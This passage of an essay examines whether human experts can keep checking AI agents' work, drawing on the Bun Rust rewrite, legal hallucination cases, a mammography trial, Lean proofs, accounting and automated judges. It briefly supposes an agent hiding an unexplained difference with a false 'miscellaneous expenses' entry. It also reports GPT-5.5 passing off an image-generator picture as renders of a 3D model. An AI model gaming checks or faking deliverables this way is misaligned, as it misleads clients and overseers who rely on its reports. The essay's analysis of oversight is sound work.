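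Suppose a firm's experts check 1,000 results from an old agent, and later 1,000 from a better one. The share of results that are flawed falls from 20% to 2%, and the share of those flawed results that the experts catch falls from 80% to 50%.

| | Old agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed results | 200 | 20 |
| Flawed results caught | 160 | 10 |
| Flawed results that escape | 40 | 10 |
| Results checked for each error caught | 6.25 | 100 |

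With the better agent, a quarter as many errors escape as with the old one, but catching each error takes 16 times as much checking. GDPval's graders needed 109 minutes per result. At that rate, catching one error would take the experts about 11 hours with the old agent and about 182 hours with the better one.

Detection can fall this much even if the experts are as careful as before. Suppose they catch 90% of obvious errors and 40% of subtle ones. If the old agent made 160 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, they caught 144 and 16, or 80% overall. If the better agent makes 4 obvious errors and 16 subtle ones, they catch on average 3.6 and 6.4, or 50% overall. The better agent makes fewer errors of both kinds, but obvious errors have fallen by a much larger proportion, so most of those left are subtle. The rarity of errors and growing trust in the agent would reduce detection further.

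The firm's work is now safer, provided the errors are no more serious than before. Even if it stopped checking, 20 flawed results would go out, half as many as when it checked everything the old agent produced. Checking everything now prevents ten errors and takes about 1,800 hours, so it is worthwhile only if an average error does more harm than losing 182 hours.

If the better agent's errors are more harmful, the total harm from escaped errors can rise even though only a quarter as many escape. It rises once the average error does more than four times as much harm as before. An hour of checking prevents as much harm as it used to only if the average error is at least 16 times as harmful. If errors are eight times as harmful, for instance, twice as much harm gets through and each hour of checking prevents half as much.

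Whether the remaining errors are more serious depends on the work. The EduPanel experts caught large errors more often than small ones, so the errors they miss should be milder in work where larger errors do more harm. But one wrong word in a liability clause can cost a company more than a hundred clumsy paragraphs. Hidden errors also have longer to do damage before anyone corrects them. And firms give better agents more important work, which can make the same kind of error more harmful.

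The firm can't see most of the table, because it observes only the number of errors caught. That number would also fall from 160 to 10 if the better agent had produced 100 flawed results and the experts had missed 90 of them. To tell these cases apart, the firm could plant 50 errors and see how many its experts find. If they found 25, the true detection rate would probably lie between 36% and 64%, which would rule out a rate of 10%. But the planted errors would have to be as hard to find as the real ones, and staff can only plant the kinds of error they know about, so the estimate will probably be too high.

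## Whether the arrangement carries over from software to other fields

A software company doesn't have to rely on planted errors to learn what its checkers miss, because users soon report many of the faults. Much of the evidence on people who direct agents, including Anthropic's study of Claude Code, comes from programming. That evidence applies to lawyers, doctors and accountants only if premise 5 holds and the arrangement works outside software too.

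Four properties make software easy to check. Tests run in seconds, and a programmer can repeat them after every change with almost no effort. A programmer can easily undo a change by going back to the previous version. Version-control programs keep a complete record of who changed what and when, so a programmer can trace a fault to the change that caused it. Many failures show quickly, when a program crashes or a page doesn't load.

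Each property helps at a different point. Tests catch errors before delivery, and quick failures expose some of the errors tests miss. Good records make the cause faster to find, and the ability to undo changes easily limits the harm. Software doesn't always have all four properties. For example, nobody can undo a leak of customers' passwords.

### The translation of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in a language called Zig. He now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 he had Claude translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors automatically.

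*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at once to rewrite Bun from Zig to Rust. Sumner was the only engineer supervising the work, and the Rust version replaced the Zig version in the project's main code after 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

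Programs did most of the checking. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Claude wrote the translation in about two days, but none of it would compile into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 errors that the Rust compiler listed.

The next check was Bun's own test suite, which on Linux had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million assertions. An assertion is a statement that must hold when the program runs, such as that a certain function returns 7. The team had written the tests in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and the Rust versions. Sumner required every test to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor, and did not skip or delete any. Other copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of code, with instructions to assume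 it was wrong.

Sumner checked other things by eye, including Claude's guide to translating each Zig pattern, the agents' output during most of the 11 days, and a large amount of new code side by side with the old. Before accepting the translation, Sumner also confirmed that the tests were really running and tried a number of commands by hand.

No single person could have read the whole change in that time. It added about a million lines, which would take roughly 1,700 hours to read at ten lines a minute. When Sumner found a fault, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it and let Claude redo the work. He therefore relied on tests to check the result and spent much of the time checking the process, which is a different job from the one proposed in the argument for a domain expert who can't program.

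The translation passed every test but introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did. In one, Claude put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from the version users receive, so the program worked for developers but failed for users. Another cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. A third displayed a stray "r" after package names.

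All 19 could be fixed, and Sumner had planned the release so that they would be found before most users encountered them. The Rust version first went into a "canary" release, an early version for people willing to report problems. Anthropic's own Claude Code ran on it from 17 June. When Sumner described the project in July, the numbered release for everyone else had not yet come out.

Bun was a favourable case even for software, because the old version already defined the intended result. A new program has no earlier version to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what the tests should check. Sumner also works for the company that sells the model. But one outside customer, the database company Prisma, reported that the Rust version handled failures that had troubled it before.

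### Citations in court and the soundness of legal advice

Lawyers support their arguments in court by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When challenged, they submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000.

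Law resembles software in the narrow matter of checking citations. Opposing lawyers are unusually good judges of whether a citation is real, because they gain from finding a fake and can look it up among the published decisions in a minute or two. They can find out as soon as they check, often within weeks of the filing.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count had reached 117 by then, which would come to about 200 for the whole quarter at the same pace, though late discoveries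 may raise that. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

The total doesn't measure how well lawyers check. Vaquill, a company that sells access to US legal data, examined the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587, so in most cases no expert had missed an error. Lawyers' entries rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026. Lawyers may have become more careless, more of them may be using AI, or courts may be looking harder. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, a figure with the same limitation.

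Calculating an error rate requires counting all filings, including those in which every citation was real. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues made such a count for medical papers, auditing nearly 2.5 million of them, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* page. One in 2,828 papers from 2023 contained an invented reference, compared with one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. A program looked up every reference, so the audit did not depend on an opponent to complain.

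Finding a real decision that a lawyer has misdescribed takes more work than finding a fabricated one. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists seven misrepresented decisions as well as the fabricated ones, and a program that only looks up names would pass all seven. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a court rule requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Checking that they are accurately cited means reading the decisions. The same article cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The tools have probably improved since.

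Removing a fake citation also leaves the argument that relied on it unsupported. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, somebody deleted the invented decisions from a filing but left the statements of law they were supposed to support. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up. Penalties and fees came to more than $110,000, the largest figure for an American lawyer in the database.

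Whether the advice was sound is harder to judge than either of these. Nobody argues the other side when a lawyer tells a client in private that a contract is safe to sign. If a dispute comes years later, the client may win despite bad advice or lose despite good advice, so even the outcome of a case is weak evidence of the advice's quality. Legal advice is therefore often a credence good, meaning that clients can't readily judge its quality even after they receive it.

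Suppose clients win 60% of their disputes after sound advice and 40% after unsound advice. If the advice was equally likely to be sound or unsound, one win raises the chance that it was sound from 50% to 60%. A firm would need about 95 disputes from each drafter to have an 80% chance of telling a good one from a bad one at the usual 5% significance level. If one contract in a hundred leads to a dispute, that is about 9,500 contracts per drafter.

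A senior lawyer can judge the wording of a contract much sooner, but one expert's opinion doesn't establish whether the wording is right. The fall in fake citations is therefore good news about a kind of error that was already easy to catch, but it is little evidence of how often AI-assisted advice is wrong.

### A trial that judged mammography as a system

A radiologist who declares a mammogram (a breast X-ray) clear may not learn for years whether that was right. A missed cancer may first appear as a lump many months later. Even then, the single case may not show that the radiologist was wrong, because the tumour could have started growing after the scan.

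Swedish researchers avoided this problem in a trial called MASAI by comparing two whole ways of screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The researchers counted *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

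The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, radiologists read each scan twice, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and only those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

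AI-supported screening reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*. A 50% cut would have required single reading for everyone, with no extra work on difficult scans. Screening with AI also found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives.

Screening can find more cancers without improving, because some tumours found early would never have caused trouble. Interval cancers, which are discovered outside the screening, are better evidence. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that fewer of the interval cancers in the AI group were advanced or aggressive.

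The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse, and it did. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but that difference could easily be chance. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A trial would need around 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a real reduction of 12%.

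MASAI compared outcomes between groups, so nobody had to judge whether a particular scan had been read well. Tumours that started growing after the scan did not distort the comparison, because random assignment had spread them about equally between the groups. Automation bias may have led some radiologists in the AI group to trust the system's wrong marks, as it did in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Even with any such errors, radiologists using AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it, with about the same share of false alarms. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

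This result favours a role for human experts, since a radiologist still read every scan. But it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group had its scans read by the AI alone. It also means a hospital can screen the same number of women with little more than half the reading. The lead author, Jessie Gommers, sees that as a chance to free radiologists for other clinical work, according to AJMC, a journal on managed care.

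Few organisations could copy the method. A clinic that screens 5,000 women a year would expect about nine interval cancers with the standard procedure, and could not tell whether a rise to eleven was due to chance. Researchers also had to follow the women for two years after screening, so any hospital that adopted AI because of the final results was relying on evidence about software at least two years old.

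### Formal proofs and the meaning of a theorem

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Other mathematicians then had to work out what the manuscripts contained and whether it was right.

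Mathematics has an advantage over law and medicine because a proof contains everything needed to judge it, so nobody has to wait for real-world outcomes. But reading a proof can take a specialist weeks. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally verify every result their own work depends on.

The program Lean removes much of that reading. A person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks that every step follows from the ones before. About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code.

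OpenAI withdrew three of the others within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repairing proofs to correcting one outdated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

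Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but a single day was only long enough to find some of the errors. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as one would expect if Lean catches sign errors. But more than half of all the manuscripts had none, so this could also be coincidence. The better reason to trust Lean on sign errors is that it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow.

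Lean can't tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one that people care about. In the terms used for other work, the theorem is the result and the proof is the process. Lean performs a nearly perfect process check and leaves the outcome judgement to a person. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean and mathematics, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and says that for every whole-number exponent *n* of 3 or more,

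$$a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

A careless version in Lean lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it, so in this case somebody would notice the mistake.

A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it may be true and easy to prove. If someone stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat could have written in the seventeenth century. Only a reader who knew what the theorem should say would notice that the statement left out most exponents.

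OpenAI's release has gaps of this kind. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code and looked no further would have wrongly concluded that the code proved the conjecture.

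Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly, but sometimes the statement depends on a long chain of definitions. The company Axiom had an AI system prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the rarest groups on the list. The author thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

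Running the check can also be hard. Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. The author's machine ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let an invalid proof through. These are engineering problems, and computers can solve most of them. Someone who knows the field still has to read the theorem, but that takes much less time than reading the proof.

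### What a reconciliation can catch

Accountants have their own quick test. In a bank reconciliation, they compare the cash balance in the company's books with the balance on the bank statement, after allowing for payments still on their way. If *B* is the balance in the books, *S* the balance on the statement, *D* the deposits that the bank has not yet recorded and *C* the cheques that it has not yet paid, then

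$$B=S+D-C$$

Suppose the bank statement for 31 March shows $52,300, one cheque for $2,100 has not cleared and no deposits are outstanding. The books should show $50,200. If an agent's books show $50,650, the $450 difference means there is an error. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, and 450 is a multiple of nine, so the accountant looks for swapped digits and finds a payment of $4,610 that the agent entered as $4,160.

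The bank keeps the statement independently of the agent, so it provides evidence from outside the work. It arrives within a month, and comparing the records with it reveals missing payments, duplicates and wrong amounts. Comparing every line finds more errors than comparing totals, because errors that cancel out leave the total unchanged.

Comparing the books with the bank's records cannot show whether the agent understood what a payment was for. Suppose the company pays $12,000 for a machine that will last four years, and the agent records the payment as a repair. The cash balance is still correct. But accountants would normally spread the machine's cost over its life, at $3,000 a year, so profit will be $9,000 too low this year and $3,000 too high in each of the next three. The errors cancel out after four years, but by then the company has reported the wrong profit to its lenders and the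 tax office every year.

Accounts can also reconcile when a company has paid a supplier who delivered nothing, since the money did leave the account, or has overestimated how many customers will pay their bills. The company can catch the false supplier by matching each invoice with an order and a delivery note. An accountant has to judge whether the estimate is reasonable, because no one can test it until customers have paid or failed to pay.

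An agent may also learn to pass the test without resolving the problem. If it can't explain a difference of $450, it can enter "miscellaneous expenses, $450" and the books will balance. Anthropic found that its models sometimes worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, and a false entry would be a workaround of this kind. The reconciliation would then miss the problem, so the accountant should separately review every entry the agent made to remove a difference.

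Accountants, auditors and financial analysts were among the professionals who graded AI work for GDPval, but nobody checked their grades against bank statements or later audits. GDPval's win rates therefore measure how often professionals liked the AI's work as much as a colleague's, not how often its figures would have passed an audit. Monthly reconciliation against bank statements provides some independent check, but only on cash.

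### Which of the four properties can be built

The table compares the fields on the four properties. It lists citations and advice separately because checking one has little in common with checking the other.

| Field | Quick tests | Easy to undo | Complete records | Failures show soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes, once someone has written them | Usually; not a data leak | Yes | Crashes do; security holes may not |
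| Law: citations | Yes | Partly; the lawyer may face a penalty | Yes | Weeks or months, if someone looks |
| Law: advice | No | Seldom, once the client has signed | The text, but often not the result | Years, or never |
| Breast screening | Not for a single scan | No | Yes, if someone links scans to later diagnoses | Up to two years |
| Mathematics | For the proof, with Lean; not for its meaning | Yes | Yes | From a day to many years |
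| Accounting | For cash balances | Entries yes; payments and tax returns less so | Mostly | A month for cash; an audit or longer for the rest |

How well the arrangement carries over varies as much within a field as between fields. Premise 5 holds for citations, cash balances and formal proofs for much the same reason as in software: they can be checked quickly and with little effort against something outside the work. It is weakest for advice, estimates and individual diagnoses, which are often what people hire experts for.

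Other fields lack some of these properties because nobody has built them. Bun could rely on over a million assertions only because programmers had spent years writing them. Lawyers could write test cases too. For a supply contract, a lawyer might list fifty situations, such as a late delivery or a bankrupt supplier, and state what the client wants to happen in each. Whoever judges a draft could then check it against the list. An accounting firm could give an agent last year's raw records and compare the books it produces with the final ones, including the auditor's corrections.

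Test cases also allow a firm to put a limit on the error rate. If an agent makes no serious error in *n* cases, the highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, follows from

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred cases without an error rule out an error rate above about 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases, which is a lot for lawyers to prepare. These limits apply only to work that resembles the cases, and only if the agent has not seen the answers. Mathematicians have a version of this practice that takes less work. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of unsolved conjectures stated in Lean. If experts have checked a statement before any AI tries to prove it, the AI can't make its task easier by changing the question.

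Staged release means giving new work to a few users first, as Sumner did with the canary version of Bun. Other fields can do this when failures show within the trial period. A company could let an agent keep the books of one small branch for three months, and check every balance, before handing over the rest. The method hardly helps with liability clauses, because a three-month trial will almost certainly end before any dispute begins.

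Where failures take years to show, a firm or a profession can keep an outcome register, which records each piece of work and its later outcome. MASAI could compare two ways of screening because it recorded how many women were screened each way and which of them later developed cancer. Charlotin's database lists failures but not the total amount of work they came from. A law firm could record who or what drafted each contract, who reviewed it, and whether it led to a dispute. To compare agents with people, it would need to assign similar contracts to each at random, or at least compare only similar contracts, because people might otherwise get all the hard ones.

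Few law firms are large enough to learn much from their own disputes, so firms or their insurers would have to pool their records. Clients may object, and many settlements are confidential. The first useful results would also be about models that nobody uses any more. The pooled records could still show which kinds of clause cause the most trouble, and experts could turn those into test cases for whatever model a firm uses next.

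## Whether AI can take over the judging

When an expert writes fifty test situations for a supply contract, a program can apply part of a lawyer's judgement. The check is faster, and the firm needs the lawyer a little less. Premise 6 is that AI won't take over the rest of that judgement. The systems that might take it over are *automated judges*, AI systems that grade or accept the work of other AI systems.

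### How experts' verdicts can train their replacement

Suppose premises 1 to 3 all hold for some kind of work, so that experts can judge it well, quickly and from the result alone. Each verdict then provides a training example, which is a piece of work labeled as good enough or not. Developers can use these examples to reward an agent for work that experts would accept, which leaves the experts less to reject. Developers can also train a second model to predict the verdicts and use it as an automated judge.

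The examples take little extra work, because checkers produce them anyway. An expert who spends 109 minutes per result, as in GDPval, gives about four verdicts a day and nearly a thousand a year, so a hundred experts would give close to 100,000.

In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Jason Wei stated the general idea as the "verifier's law", which says that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. People agree on what a good solution is, they can check one in seconds, they can check many at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. The law is a rule of thumb, but its conditions are much the same as those that make a human checker useful. So the better the case for human checkers in some kind of work, the sooner we should expect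 AI to do that work without them.

Research on human expertise supports the same conclusion. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 paper in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that an expert's intuition is reliable if the field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Machine-learning systems also need regularities to learn and extensive practice with feedback.

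The Codifier's Curse is an economic version of the argument that experts train their own replacements. Catalini and colleagues write the growth of the knowledge that machines can use as

$$\dot K=\delta\,(A+K_{IP})(T_{nm}+T_m)+\beta\,T_{nm}$$

Here *A* is public knowledge and *K*<sub>IP</sub> is what firms hold privately, such as logs of unusual cases. *T*<sub>m</sub> is the time people spend on work that somebody has learned to measure, and *T*<sub>nm</sub> is the time they spend on work that nobody has learned to measure, including checking. *δ* is the productivity of research, and *β* is the rate at which firms' systems capture what experts do.

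The first term represents ordinary research. The second is the curse, because it grows with every hour of expert checking even if nobody does any research. As more expert knowledge is recorded, more tasks become cheap to automate. Unusual cases, which justified the expert's fee, become routine once somebody has solved and logged them. Experts as a group would gain by withholding their verdicts, but each expert does better by selling theirs, because a competitor would otherwise sell similar knowledge.

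Experts may also have less to check when an agent becomes good enough to need little checking. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch AI's tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task in its daily work.

Tacit standards, which experts apply without being able to state them, are often cited as a barrier to automated judging. They were a stronger barrier to older software, which needed explicit rules, than they are to a system that learns from examples of accepted and rejected work. Rare cases are a greater obstacle because they provide few examples. A lawyer who sees a certain clause once in five years produces one example of it in that time, and the law may have changed before the next.

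Judging is also hard to hand over to AI when experts disagree about the standard, as the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies did. But once somebody chooses which expert's standard to use, a developer can train a model on that expert's ratings.

In fields where experts wait years to find out whether they were right, their verdicts may be wrong, and a model that learns from those verdicts will also learn the mistakes. The model could still replace the experts, because clients could not tell its verdicts from the experts' own.

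### A judge tuned on last year's models

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief, and decide whether a paying client would accept the agent's work. The *automation rate* is the share of projects in which it is at least as good as the professional's.

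Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale Labs, built an automated judge. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the judge as an agent that opens both sets of files, inspects them as a client would and decides whether to accept the AI's work. The developers adjusted a single pass mark until the judge's acceptance rate for four older models matched the human rate, then applied the judge to two newer models.

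| Model | Human acceptance rate | Automated judge's acceptance rate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | about 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | about 2.3× |

Even if the judge accepted everything that the human evaluators accepted, the evaluators rejected about 65% of the GPT-5.5 work it accepted and about 56% of the Opus 4.8 work.

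The judge put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical orders. It can therefore help a developer tell whether a new model beats the old one. But a ranking of models doesn't help a client decide whether to pay for a particular floor plan.

The Center illustrates the problem with a brief that asked for a floor plan and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. A render is a picture that software computes from a 3D model, so it shows the client what a builder working from the model would build. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model that the picture did not show. To catch the fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes. Agents are still weak at operating such programs, so an automated judge tends to miss the mistakes that agents tend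 to make.

The test set-up may have contributed to the overestimate. The Center pairs its agents with an AI critic that checks each piece of work against the brief, and the agent revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. This improves the results, but it probably removes more of the faults that an AI can detect than of those it can't, which would make the finished work look better to an automated judge than to a person.

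Retuning the judge on the newer models should correct the pass mark, but this requires new human verdicts. The best automation rate in the human evaluations rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, so a pass mark goes out of date quickly. A firm with an automated judge would still need experts, but only enough to judge a sample of each new model's work.

GDPval's automated grader came closer to the experts. According to the Center for AI Safety, it agreed with them about five percentage points less often than they agreed with each other, or about 66% of the time instead of 71%. OpenAI itself calls it "not a full substitute" for expert graders. Under the simple assumptions that made each expert right about 82% of the time, the grader's accuracy *b* follows from

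$$0.82\,b+0.18\,(1-b)=0.66$$

which gives *b* = 0.75. Seven points of accuracy may be a price worth paying where the alternative is a review that costs $86. The estimate assumes, however, that the grader's mistakes are independent of the experts' mistakes.

### The right order and the wrong pass mark

The freelance judge was too lenient, but not all automated judges are. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) audited 33 judge set-ups built on six model families. It compared them with a survey in which people rated AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in, on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits.

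The workers rated 61.1% of the responses 7 or higher. The automated judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%, depending on the set-up. Of the 33 set-ups, 29 gave lower scores than the workers on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the harshest, by more than three points. The set-up with the smallest average error scored responses only 0.12 points too high, but it accepted about 78% of them because many of its scores were close to the pass mark.

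An AI judge can rank work in the same order as an expert and still be useless for deciding which work to accept. In Lyu and Thompson's example, a paralegal rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an AI judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both rank the summaries in the same order, but the paralegal would accept three of them and the AI judge would reject all five.

The judges were not especially good at ordering responses either. Given two responses that a worker had rated differently, the best of the nearly complete set-ups picked the one the worker had rated higher 65.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A simple statistical program with no understanding of the work, based only on which words a response contained, reached 64.3%, though it had the advantage of being trained on more than 36,000 of the survey's ratings.

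Correcting the scores with human ratings removed most of the average error, but the corrected scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the remaining variation must come from differences between workers, since only one person rated each response and two might well have disagreed. The survey also relied on people's own reports of their experience, so a panel of proven experts could have set a different pass mark.

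Lyu and Thompson also cite a theorem by Dorner and colleagues about combining an automated judge with a sample of human verdicts. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, adding it can at most halve the number of human verdicts needed for an equally precise estimate. A firm that uses the newest model for the work will rarely have a better one to judge it.

### Where AI reviewers do as well as experts

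The best case for automated judging comes from scientific peer review. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists who knew the subfields rated 2,960 separate criticisms on whether they were correct, important and backed by enough evidence.

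GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a composite of the three standards, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper, a statistically significant difference. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported by evidence. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made.

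This comparison favours AI in one respect. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms, while human reviewers could write any number. A typical AI review contained four criticisms, and a typical human review contained seven. If the composite is roughly the share of criticisms that met every standard, the best human would make three or four good criticisms in a review of seven, and GPT-5.2 would make two or three in a review of four. An editor who wants to find as many real faults as possible might still prefer the human review.

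The AI reviewers also had weaknesses that the humans did not share. Most of their incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers, or inflating minor issues. Under premise 3, a domain expert should contribute knowledge of those methods. But the scientists spent 469 hours judging the reviewers, or nearly six hours per paper.

A later study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), used 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays academics well to comment on drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same drafts, in one version with the same guidelines as the academics and no outside tools. GPT-5.5 compared the reviews and preferred Claude's by wide margins on every criterion. Claude's reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

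In King and Worthington's study, an AI judged peer reviews written by AI and by humans. Because an AI judge might favor AI work, they used a judge from a different company, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether style explained the preference for AI reviews, and checked claims against the manuscripts. They also asked former journal editors to judge a sample. Dolan (2026) reported in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. The study didn't measure whether papers improved more after AI reviews.

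Even a review full of good criticisms can miss serious errors, and editors can't see those missed errors when they compare two reviews. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real papers with planted errors. For one randomly chosen astrophysics paper, a researcher checked by hand whether the reviews mentioned the errors, without knowing which system had written which review. The reviews mentioned them in 31% of cases, though one paper can't establish a general rate.

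Human reviewers are not a reliable standard either. Kim and colleagues describe experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. An automated judge that agreed only moderately with one committee might therefore be as good as a second committee.

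*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes how to teach an automated judge an expert standard. Goldfarb and colleagues, most of them at the company Forum AI, interviewed senior practitioners about the reasons for their verdicts on particular AI answers, then turned those reasons into written standards. Other experts applied the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled disagreements. Developers then adjusted an automated judge until it matched the resulting verdicts about as well as the experts matched each other, or until it stopped improving.

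The company tried this on AI answers about the news. When two experts judged whether answers were neutral, their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge reached an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds, so we can't use the two numbers to tell whether the judge was more consistent than the experts. The judge scored higher than leading models without the expert standards on every measure of how well it assessed the quality of sources.

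Forum AI was testing its own method, on a topic where the standards can be written down. Still, the result is what the self-undermining argument predicts. The experts supplied the standard and settled the hard cases, and the judge could then run without them. They will have more work when the news raises a question that the standards don't cover, but far less than if they read every answer themselves. Mathematics has already gone through a similar change, with Lean checking the proofs and people checking what the theorems mean.

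### Why shared blind spots matter more than average accuracy

Suppose an agent delivers 1,000 results, of which 100 are faulty, and a firm can choose between two automated judges.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 95% | 90% |
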